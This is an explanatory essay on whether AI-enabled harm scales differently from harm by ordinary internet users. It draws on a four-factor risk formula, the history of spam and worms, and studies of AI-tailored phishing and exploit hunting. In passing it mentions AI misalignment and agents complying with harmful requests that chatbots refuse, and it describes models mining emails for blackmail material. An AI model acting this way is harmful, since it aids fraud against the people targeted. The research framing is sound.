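# Whether harm done with AI scales differently from harm done by individual internet users

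## What is being compared, and what "scale" means

People have used the internet for decades to defraud, harass and deceive one another, and to break into one another's computers. They now also have AI systems that write text and computer code on request. "Scale" here means how harm grows as AI gets cheaper, more capable and more common. Harm done with AI might grow the way online crime did, only further, or it might follow a different pattern, with different limits and different ways of stopping it.

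One side of the comparison is many separate people online, each with limited time and skills. A fraudster who needs ten minutes to write a convincing letter to a stranger can write about fifty in an eight-hour day. A thousand such fraudsters can write about fifty thousand, each with their own style and mistakes. Ordinary software has long been able to send the same message to millions of people (a scalable attack), but fitting a message to its reader (a tailored attack) still took somebody's time.

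In the second picture, one AI system answers millions of people at once. OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, said at the end of July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December, ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. No human writer or programmer has served so many people, and OpenAI can serve more by adding computers.

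### Models, agents, operators and open weights

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text until it can produce text or code in reply to instructions. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The finished weights are a computer file, so running another copy of the model takes computing power but no further training.

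An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or computer controls, so that it can carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. A chatbot can draft a fraudulent letter, while an agent could also look up the recipient, send the letter and deal with the reply. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are quickly becoming more powerful and more common, and they often comply with harmful requests that the same model would refuse as a chatbot.

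The operator is the company that runs a model on its own computers and gives users access through an app or an interface for other software. Because every request passes through its machines, the operator can apply safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, automated detection and account bans. It can also change the model for all users at once.

An open-weight model has no such gatekeeper, because its developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot recall the weights, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than they can with a closed model. It put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. The picture of one model under one company's control is roughly right for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT combines several models, but it leaves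 out a good deal of AI use that no company monitors.

The two pictures also overlap. Misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to harm others, has a human being in it by definition. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, distinguish it from three other routes to harm:

- misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent;
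- mistakes, where the system does damage without recognising it;
- structural risks, which come out of the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault.

They add that real cases often mix these. Most AI misuse so far has involved a person using a model to help with their own purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A fraudster with a chatbot account is therefore both an individual internet user and someone doing harm with AI. A billion users remain separate people rather than a single actor, and most of them want something harmless, but the model changes how much each of them can get done.

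### Four factors of harm

To say how harm grows, it helps to take it apart. Call one try at causing harm, such as one fraudulent message or one intrusion, an attempt. Then:

**expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success**

The breakdown comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, who have used it to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Risk analysts in other industries usually multiply three terms: how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to its end, and how much harm results. Murray and colleagues split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI could make attacking attractive to more people and could also let each attacker work faster, and an estimate of total attempts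 would not separate these effects.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each send 100 messages a year, 1% of the messages succeed, and each success costs the victim $500. Multiplying these factors gives a total loss of $500,000 a year.

| | At first | After every factor doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $500 | $1,000 |
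| Expected harm per year | $500,000 | $8,000,000 |

If each of the four factors doubles, harm grows sixteenfold (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). A technology that raises all four modestly can therefore do more damage than one that raises a single factor a lot. A fall in one factor can also cancel a rise in another. If each fraudster sends ten times as many messages but the success rate drops to a tenth, total losses stay the same.

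For harm that has already happened, the formula holds by arithmetic. Attempts per actor is attempts divided by actors, the chance of success is successes divided by attempts, and damage per success is damage divided by successes. Multiplying these by the number of actors cancels everything except total damage. Forecasting is harder because the factors move together. For example, a cheap tool may bring in many new fraudsters who are worse at fraud than the old ones, raising the number of actors but lowering the chance of success. The factors also differ in how much they can grow. A 1% chance of success can rise a hundredfold at most, and a fraudster cannot take more than the victim can pay or borrow. Attempts per actor can grow much more once a machine does the work, because the limits are then computing power and the supply of targets.

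The chance of success also usually depends on several steps, and Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of each one separately. If an intrusion has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI system that made one of those steps certain to succeed would double that to about 6%, but most attempts would still fail.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that little data links actual harm to the use of AI, so they fill the gap with structured expert judgement. They do not claim that their method suits diffuse harms that build up through knock-on effects over time, such as labour market disruption. This limit matters here because some worries about AI are about effects that nobody can count in attempts and successes.

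### More of the same, or something new

McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (*Wake Forest Law Review*), complain that judges and lawmakers use the word "scale" intuitively, mostly to mean "more". They separate two senses. "Scale is more" covers cases where more of an activity produces more of the same kinds of effect. The effects need not grow in proportion to the activity, and their growth may at some point justify a new law, but they remain the same kinds of effect. "Scale is different" covers cases where new kinds of effect appear once there is enough of the activity.

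Much existing law assumes the first sense. McKenna and Hartzog cite the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who observes that penalties are often a fixed sum multiplied by the number of victims, such as $10,000 for each person wiretapped. Their clearest example of the second sense is vaccination. A disease stops spreading when enough people have immunity, but a population at 80% of the necessary level does not get 80% of that protection. If the disease keeps circulating, it also has more chances to mutate into strains that the vaccine does not cover.

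Scale can change a problem in at least four ways, on their account:

- **The people affected may change.** A company that collects data on enough people can draw conclusions about others whose data it never held. A large data breach can likewise expose people who were not in the stolen files, because one piece of information leads to another.
- **New problems may emerge.** One employer with an arbitrary hiring rule does limited damage, since the next employer will be arbitrary in some other way. If every employer uses the same software, the same applicants lose every time.
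- **Old assumptions about costs and benefits may fail.** Anyone may read a public web page and take notes. Software that copies millions of pages produces a searchable record of people's lives that nobody would have had the time to compile by hand, and the effort involved used to protect them.
- **The remedies that work may change.** Suing over a single lie can make sense, while suing over each of a million automated lies does not. It also matters who is behind them. Billions of harmful acts may come from 100 bad actors or from a million, and a policy that suits one case may be useless in the other.

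McKenna and Hartzog acknowledge that the four overlap, and they do not claim the list is complete. They also do not think that greater scale always calls for more regulation. When rare conduct becomes normal, people and companies have a reason to adapt, and some of the harm may shrink.

This argument is conceptual and its examples come mostly from privacy and online platforms, so it cannot settle how AI misuse behaves, but it does show what evidence to look for. If AI lets fraudsters send more messages of the kind they already send, with similar results, scale means more of the same harm, and the four factors describe the change well. If the flood of messages makes people stop trusting genuine ones, that is a new harm that even the unsuccessful attempts help to cause, and the formula has no factor for it. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues allow for a similar possibility, that simply automating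 what humans can already do, at much larger scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish.

### The person who already has the internet

Any claim that AI adds to harm needs a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea into the debate over open-weight models, measuring added risk against closed models or older technology such as web search. For the comparison with ordinary internet users, marginal risk is the expected harm when people have AI minus the expected harm when the same people have everything except AI.

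The answer can depend on the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 100 people can manage a certain harmful task with no tools, 10 in 100 with a search engine, and 12 in 100 with a search engine and a language model. AI seems to raise the success rate sixfold compared with having no tools, but only by a fifth compared with having a search engine. The second figure is the useful one, because almost anyone who could misuse a language model is already online, and the first figure includes the effect of the internet. Kapoor and colleagues give the real example of open models, which can produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, though the same information is on the public internet. The gain in a person's performance on a harmful task with AI, compared to without it, is called uplift, and it should also be measured against people with a search engine.

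Existing defences belong in the baseline too. An email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask analysts to set out the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences before looking for evidence of added risk. Analysts should then consider how easily defenders could respond and what the analysis assumes. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies are insufficient to show that open models had added to the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

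"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its method to two cases. It rates the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers have long had tools for this and defenders can use the new ones too. It rates the marginal risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because Photoshop required skill, whereas a suitably adapted image model lets a novice produce pictures of a particular person.

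Such verdicts go out of date. The one on software flaws dates from February 2024. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The baseline can also drift if analysts compare each new model only with the one before it. Ten releases that each add 10% to the risk leave it about 2.6 times as high as at the start, even if each increase looks minor. The report warns about this kind of accumulation, which is a good reason to keep the internet user without AI as the fixed baseline.

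The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release does not settle how much harm follows, because users can later retrain an open-weight model in ways that weaken its protections.

Given this baseline, the comparison depends on how AI changes each factor. AI may add actors by enabling unskilled people to do serious harm, or it may mainly save time for those who could do it anyway. The number of attempts depends on how far the cost of a tailored attempt falls and how many more attempts follow. As attempts multiply, the chance of success may stay the same, or some other step may become the limit. An operator can block part of the misuse of its own model, but it is uncertain how much, and how much of the rest moves to open-weight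 models. The damage may also change when millions of people and businesses depend on one model and it fails all of them in the same way. Finally, the comparison depends on whether defenders gain as much as attackers from using the same models.

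## How harm by people online grew before AI

Individual internet users were doing damage on a large scale decades before language models existed. They could harm many people at once because code and messages take almost no effort to copy.

### Programs that spread by themselves

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. It got into computers through flaws in common network software and by guessing weak passwords. About 60,000 computers were on the internet at the time, and the usual rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of them. Morris had programmed it to check whether a machine already held a copy, but also to install itself anyway one time in seven, in case administrators faked the answer. This happened so often that copies piled up and the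 machines became very slow.

On 4 May 2000, emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began to spread from the Philippines. The attachment looked like a love letter, but opening it ran a short script that overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's Microsoft Outlook address book. The script infected an estimated tens of millions of computers, most of them within about ten days. Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila, admitted many years later that he had written it. He said he had wanted other people's passwords so that he could get online without paying.

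This kind of growth takes no further work from the program's author. If each infected computer infects two more, the twenty-fifth round alone adds over 30 million. But neither program could distinguish a rich victim from a poor one, or a hospital's computer from a student's, or adapt its approach to the person using the computer.

### Reach or depth

Worms and mass emails are scalable attacks. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compared them with tailored attacks, which he called targeted or non-scalable. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, defined the two by how the cost C depends on the number of people attacked, N:

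- in a scalable attack, doubling the number of people less than doubles the cost: C(2N) < 2C(N);
- in a tailored attack, doubling the number of people doubles the cost: C(2N) = 2C(N).

Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million fraudulent emails costs hardly more than sending five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* put it when Herley presented the work. The attacker's takings follow the same rule in both cases:

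**reward = N × Y × V**

Y, the yield, is the share of people attacked who fall for the attack, and V is the average amount the attacker gets from each victim. The number of people attacked, Y and V correspond to the attempts, chance of success and damage per success in the four-factor formula, seen from the attacker's side.

One real spam campaign sent about 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. Suppose it only broke even, so it also cost $2,800. An attacker with the same budget who instead targets people individually, spending an hour on each at the US minimum wage of $7.25, can reach 386 people. The spam campaign reaches about 900,000 times as many.

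Tailoring improves the yield. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails (messages that imitate a trusted sender to obtain a password), while 72% fell for emails that used information about them. This 4.5-fold increase is very small against a shortfall of several hundred thousand. Real spam has a far lower yield than 16%, so a skilled attacker might gain more by tailoring. Herley grants this possibility but doubts that yield alone could close the gap.

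The mass mailer could not easily personalize emails either. If tailoring all 350 million emails had raised revenue 4.5-fold, each email would have earned an extra $0.000028, enough to pay for about a seventieth of a second of work at the minimum wage.

Attackers therefore had to choose between reaching many people superficially and putting effort into a few. Tailoring an attack made sense mainly when the victim was worth much more than average. For example, if a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, but a tailored attacker gets 1,000 times as much from each victim, the tailored attacker must succeed with ten times the share of targets to earn as much. This requires wealth to be concentrated among a few people whom the attacker can identify, such as company finance directors. Most people are not worth targeting in this way. The claim that AI removes the choice between reach and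 effort depends on whether software can now do the work of tailoring at close to the cost of copying a message.

Mass attacks also lower the price of stolen passwords by increasing the supply. A mass attacker can respond by sending more messages, because each extra message takes almost no money or effort. The lower price hurts tailored attackers more, because they still have to spend hours on each target.

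### Why most people escaped

Close to two billion people used the internet by 2010, and many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed in any year. Security experts often treat a person as only as safe as their weakest defence, which would imply that almost everyone should have been a victim.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that a determined attacker with one victim in mind needs only one weak point, but someone who attacks a million people has to make a profit across all the attempts, including those that bring in nothing. Their example is a bank customer whose account can be opened with their dog's name. Knowing customers' dogs' names would get a thief into an occasional account, but finding out a million of them would cost far more than those accounts would bring in.

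As a hypothetical example, suppose ten minutes of research on each person costs $1, so researching a million people costs $1 million. If one person in 10,000 uses their dog's name as a password and has $1,000 to steal, the thief gets into 100 accounts and takes $100,000. Each of those 100 people would have been a profitable target alone, but the thief loses $900,000 overall because he couldn't tell in advance who they were.

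In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calculated how well a thief must be able to identify profitable targets. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and one attack in 20 must pay off, the thief needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, even after decades of research on millions of cases, a mammogram comes back positive about 14.5 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it. Getting started is also hard, because the thief needs a large collection of past victims to learn what profitable targets look like.

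A thief who gets into a victim's bank account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. A mule is useful once or twice before the bank notices. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limited this kind of theft. This would also explain reports that stolen bank logins sold for a tiny fraction of the account balance.

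The argument fits the low number of victims, but it is a model, not a measurement, and it applies only to attackers who want money. A man stalking a former partner does not need to break even, nor does a government agency reading a dissident's email. Their victims are still only as secure as their weakest link. Such attacks were rare because few attackers cared enough about any given person to spend days on them.

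### What spam earned, and who took the payments

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) directly measured the returns on one mass attack. In *Spamalytics*, they infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. They ran eight machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the computers sending the spam. They altered those orders so that the links in some of the emails led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, where they could count the visitors.

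Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88. That is one attempted purchase for roughly every 12 million emails, whereas advertising by post gets a response from about 2% of recipients. Two other campaigns, which tried to trick people into installing the Storm botnet's own software, succeeded more often, with one victim for about every 226,000 addresses.

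The researchers saw only about 1.5% of Storm's network, so they scaled up their results and estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day. Even so, profit margins looked thin. Hiring somebody else to send those 350 million emails would have cost around $28,000 at the going rate of about $80 per million, ten times what they brought in, so Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves. They warned against applying their rates to other campaigns because they had studied only one botnet.

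Filters lowered spammers' success rate, but they also changed how spammers worked. When email providers began to block known senders, spammers moved to networks of other people's infected computers. When filters began to recognise the text, spammers wrote software that varied each message. They also made up for some of the lower success rate by sending more messages, which they could do because each one cost so little to send. One estimate from the time put the total at over 120 billion spam messages a day.

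Getting paid was harder to scale. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders with the shops it advertised. A single sale could involve many parties. In one case, a botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra that linked to a site with a Russian domain name and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from Chennai in India ten days later.

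Most of these parties were easy to replace. A domain name could cost less than a dollar, and spammers could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of infected computers. Banks were harder to replace, because few would knowingly take such customers and a shop that lost its bank needed days or weeks to arrange a new account. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, so sending more email did not make spammers less dependent on them.

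Spammers' reliance on a few banks was a weak point, but targeting it would not end spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the parent company of one of the banks had already stopped working with the customer concerned. It added that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and that much spam does not sell goods, so closing a shop's bank account would not affect it.

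Spam cost other people far more than it earned spammers. Herley cites an estimate that all the world's spammers together earned tens of millions of dollars a year, while Levchenko and colleagues describe an anti-spam industry worth billions. Most of that money was spent dealing with messages that never sold anything, so a count of successful attempts leaves this cost out.

### A few people with a very large output

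Some people reached wide audiences without automation. Two studies of Twitter linked accounts to US voter records to identify the real people spreading false news. Both counted links to websites that look like news outlets but lack normal editorial checks, and did not assess whether each story was false.

In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) followed 16,442 accounts. They found that 0.1% of the accounts, which they called "supersharers", posted 79.8% of the links to fake news sites. The typical supersharer tweeted 71 times a day, while the typical account overall tweeted once every ten days. Exposure was also concentrated, with 1% of accounts receiving 80% of it. Grinberg and colleagues thought that many supersharers were partly automated, based on how much they tweeted and some technical signs. However, 0.1% of the panel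 is only about 16 accounts, too few to say much about who the supersharers were.

*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) found that 2,107 of 664,391 voters, or 0.3%, accounted for 80% of the links to fake news shared by the panel during the 2020 US election. Their average age was 58, and most were women. At most about 7% looked like bots, and the group's posting times and apps showed no sign of unusual automation. About three quarters of their posts were retweets. The researchers could not rule out more sophisticated software, but the simplest explanation is that these people retweeted by hand, day after day.

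Only about 5% of the voters in the panel followed a supersharer, but those who did got around a quarter of their false news from supersharers. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimate that the presidential campaigns would have had to spend about $20 million on advertising to get the same reach. The study is evidence more about reach than harm, because it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or vote, and it is unclear how many supersharers meant to mislead.

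Averages can mislead when a few people do most of the sharing. On Twitter, supersharers made up 0.3% of the panel but posted four fifths of its links to false news. The average supersharer posted 2.8 of these links a day, compared with 0.01 for the average panel member. Limits on heavy users can therefore reduce false news substantially. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, a cap of 20 political links a day per account cut false news by 32% and affected only 1% of what people other than supersharers posted.

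A supersharer gets this reach because other people write the stories and Twitter makes them easy to pass on. The supersharer adds time and persistence, which run out fairly quickly. Even supersharers averaged only about 16 political links a day.

### Crime as a service

Morris and de Guzman wrote their own programs, but most later criminals did not have to. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces this change from the 1980s and early 1990s, when a small number of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into systems themselves. As more people came online in the 1990s, beginners started to use tools that others had made, often without understanding them.

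Those tools were hard to use, so people began selling help with setting them up. Sellers then found they could earn more by running the tools themselves and charging for the result. A buyer who wanted a website knocked offline could pay for that without touching the software. Researchers call this model cybercrime as a service. Since the 2000s it has let groups specialise, with one breaking into computers, another renting out a botnet and a third running the fraud. Some of the work needed only a few low-paid employees with almost no technical skill.

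The spam trade was organised in much the same way by 2010. Levchenko and colleagues describe online shops that provided the website, payment processing and delivery, and paid spammers a commission of 30–50% on each sale. A spammer could rent a botnet instead of building one. Control of a thousand infected computers cost about $200 for computers in Western countries and $5–10 for computers in Asia.

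So the skill needed for common kinds of online crime had been falling for years before chatbots could help. Ready-made services therefore belong in the baseline alongside search engines. But they did not remove all the work. Hughes and colleagues name the dull parts of the business as a key barrier to growth: administration, dealing with customers, and turning the proceeds into usable money while banks and police try to prevent it. They also argue that this underground seldom invents new kinds of attack and mostly adapts what academic researchers, security companies and governments have developed.

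### Where growth still needed people

The "Nigerian prince" fraud, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for an advance payment, begins as a scalable attack, since one person can send the first email to millions of people. It becomes a tailored attack when people reply, because the fraudster must then hold a conversation with each of them that may last for weeks. A far-fetched story can help the fraudster by putting off sceptical readers before he spends any time on them.

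Of the four factors in the formula, attempts per actor had by far the most room to grow before AI, provided that the attempts were copies or simple variations. The number of actors could also grow as people became able to buy services instead of learning skills, but each newcomer still had to find the sellers, pay them and do the remaining work. Raising the chance of success usually meant learning about the victim and replying convincingly, which took a person's time. Raising the damage per success also took time, because someone had to choose profitable victims, keep them talking and move the money. A fraudster who wanted to hold twice as many conversations with victims had to work twice as long or hire someone.

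## What AI does to the cost of a tailored attack

For a few cents, a language model can do much of the reading and writing that used to make tailored attacks slow and rare. If it does this well enough, an attacker can reach many people and still adapt to each of them, which is the best reason to think that AI changes how harm scales. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade note in *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (2026) that Herley did not expect personalizing a mass attack to be profitable, and that with AI this "might no longer hold true".

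An AI-tailored attack still costs more with each extra target, because the model has to tailor the attack again each time, but the added cost may be cents instead of dollars.

### Breadth and depth together

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, set out the economics. Most of them worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or ETH Zurich, and they had in mind a capable criminal group that wants money:

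**value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of developing the attack**

The last term covers finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing a program that exploits it. This costs about the same however many people use the software. An obscure program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than a well-tested one with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times easier. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software, so obscure software stays fairly safe even when badly written.

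Criminals also tend to treat all their victims alike. They use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, which works because almost everyone wants their files back. Many victims would pay more to keep a particular message or photograph private, but somebody would have to search their files to find it.

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and makes $2 per victim, so it needs 5,000 victims to break even. If AI cuts the development cost to $100, the attack needs only 50. If AI also raises the profit to $20 per victim, by working out what each victim would pay for, the attack needs only five.

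Carlini and colleagues predict that criminals will start to attack software with few users, because finding its flaws will cost little. They also predict that criminals will tailor attacks to ordinary people, for example by having a model search a victim's messages and photos for blackmail material.

The same flexibility helps with unfamiliar computers. In one test on servers the researchers had set up, an agent needed only one set of instructions to tamper with the login systems of five differently built web applications. A conventional program would have needed a separate version for each.

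Language models' mistakes do less harm to a criminal than they would to a hospital or a bank. If 10% of attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the criminal loses about 10% of the takings.

### When an ordinary person becomes worth attacking

A tailored message pays for itself when the attacker takes enough from the few people who fall for it to cover the cost of writing to everyone else:

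**break-even takings per victim = cost per message ÷ chance of success**

Suppose 2% of messages succeed. If each message takes $5 of labour to write, the attacker has to get more than $250 from each victim to make a profit ($5 ÷ 0.02). If a model writes each message for 5 cents, the break-even amount falls to $2.50.

The table divides a hypothetical town of 100,000 people into three groups to show who becomes profitable to target. The last two columns give the attacker's average profit per message, including the 98% that fail.

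| Group | People | Takings per victim | Profit per message at $5 | Profit per message at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1,000 | $1,000 | $15.00 | $19.95 |
| Middling | 19,000 | $100 | −$3.00 | $1.95 |
| Poor | 80,000 | $10 | −$4.80 | $0.15 |

At $5 a message, only the 1,000 rich people are worth writing to. Twenty of them fall for it and lose a total of $20,000. At 5 cents, everyone in town is worth writing to, and 2,000 people lose a total of $74,000. The number of victims grows a hundredfold, but the money stolen less than quadruples because the new victims have less to take. This kind of harm can therefore seem to grow much faster when measured by the number of victims than by the money lost.

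The attacker also no longer needs to know who is rich. Writing to the whole town would bring in $74,000. It would cost $500,000 at $5 per message, but only $5,000 at 5 cents. In this example, the difficulty of picking out profitable victims no longer protects most people.

The example assumes that a model can do the work for cents and that its messages succeed as often as a person's.

### Reading half a million emails

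Carlini and colleagues tested the first of these on a public collection of about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They used the emails to represent the contents of hacked computers. They first searched the emails for passwords, comparing language models with a conventional tool that companies use to find sensitive data in their own files.

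| | Conventional tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | just over 300 | over 600 |
| Share of finds that were correct | just under 70% | over 95% |
| Cost of searching all the emails | $1.50 | $60–100 |

The model found twice as many passwords with far fewer false alarms, but it cost at least 40 times as much. The researchers estimate that a thief would do better with the model only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. They warn against reading much into the number of passwords found, because people emailed passwords more freely in 2002 than they do now.

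The gap widened in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found 21 passwords, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The model's results changed by no more than 6%. A criminal who uses a model can therefore work in many countries without writing new software for each.

The second search was closer to what a human blackmailer would do. The researchers gave a model all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. By comparing how one man wrote to a colleague and to his wife, the model correctly worked out that he was having an affair with the colleague. A keyword search would not reliably find this. However, one confirmed case does not establish an accuracy rate, and a blackmailer would also want to know how often the model reports affairs that did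 not happen.

Of the models, only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this search reliably, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. A total of $3,000 would be $20 per employee, which is too much to spend on people chosen at random.

The evidence for the prediction about little-used software was a little weaker. Carlini and colleagues picked 200 Chrome add-ons, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and had a model look for security flaws in their code. It reported flaws in 54. People checked the reports by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. A company with millions of users pays an average reward of about $501 for this general type of flaw, so Carlini and colleagues doubted that criminals could yet make money from add-ons that hardly anyone uses. When they reported the flaws to the developers, only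 one replied and fixed the problem, which suggests that such flaws can go unfixed for a long time.

### How fast the price is falling

In 2025, some of these attacks worked but cost too much, and Carlini and colleagues based their case on falling prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, which means it halves in a little over three months. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary, gives the example of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions. The price of doing so fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths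 of a cent within 18 months.

Other estimates differ, partly because the rate depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, and an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of ninefold to 900-fold a year. Even at fivefold a year, the price halves about every five months.

If prices fall 13-fold a year, they fall about 47-fold over 18 months. That would cut the cost of searching the Enron emails for secrets from $3,000 to $64, or 43 cents per employee, and the cost of finding each serious flaw in the browser add-ons from $90 to about $2. If prices fall fivefold a year, the email search would cost about $270. These figures assume that the price of using AI to read emails and code has fallen as fast as the price of using it to answer exam questions, which may be wrong. They also leave out the wages of the people who checked the flaws by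 hand, which have not fallen at that rate. Even so, some thieves who could not afford the email search in 2025 may be able to afford it now.

### Emails from people and from models

Phishing is the best place to check whether AI-tailored messages work, because researchers can send emails and count who clicks. It also matters in practice, since in one industry study tailored emails made up only 0.1% of all phishing but were linked to 66% of data breaches.

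Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, ran an experiment in 2024 with 101 people from universities and the surrounding areas. The participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the researchers would try to trick them. Heiding and colleagues divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

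| Email | Clicked the link | Time or cost per email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 12% | – |
| By human experts | 54% | about 34 minutes to research and write by hand |
| By AI alone | 54% | about 4 cents |
| By AI, with a person checking | 56% | under 3 minutes of the person's time |

For the AI emails, an agent searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, which a model turned into an email. The profile was accurate and detailed in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

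The equal scores for AI and experts are weaker evidence than they look. With about 25 people in a group, the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere between 35% and 70%. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same invitation to a research project, which they had designed to interest people in many fields. So the experiment compares emails that AI tailored to each person with a good general-purpose email by experts. The 34 minutes come from a separate exercise, in which two of the researchers did the AI tool's work by hand for four targets.

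A much larger experiment had a different result. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. They found public information about only 4,010 of them. Of these, 3,310 got an email tailored by AI and 100 got one tailored by a senior security researcher, who had five minutes for research and two for writing. The rest of the staff got one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by AI.

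| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 24.2% |

Tailoring by AI nearly tripled the click rate, while tailoring by a person raised it about sixfold. Part of the increase from AI tailoring may come from who received the emails, because the tailored ones went only to staff with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. As a check, about 600 people with public information were sent a generic email, and the click rate was about 5% for the human-written version and 7% for the AI-written one. Among similar people, then, tailoring by AI raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

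Having more information did not help the AI either. Its emails got clicks from over 12% of the people with short or medium-length profiles but only about 6% of those with long ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from the subject, which made the emails vaguer.

The researchers think a real attacker could do better. They used small, free models on their own computer, the largest far below the best available, and the university had warned staff to expect a phishing test. On the other hand, they had the university's spam filter let every email through, so the click rates do not account for messages a filter would have stopped.

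Two newer studies do not settle the matter, because neither measured whether people clicked on emails they believed were real. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-tailored emails as realistic and were less suspicious of the ones that seemed more personal. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew the messages were simulated.

### The price of a click

AI emails can cost much less per click than a skilled person's, even if they work less than half as often. Czybik and colleagues' system produced each email in 45 seconds for about 3 cents, or about 30 cents per click. Their security researcher took seven minutes per email, which costs about $4 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use. That comes to about $17 per click, more than 50 times as much.

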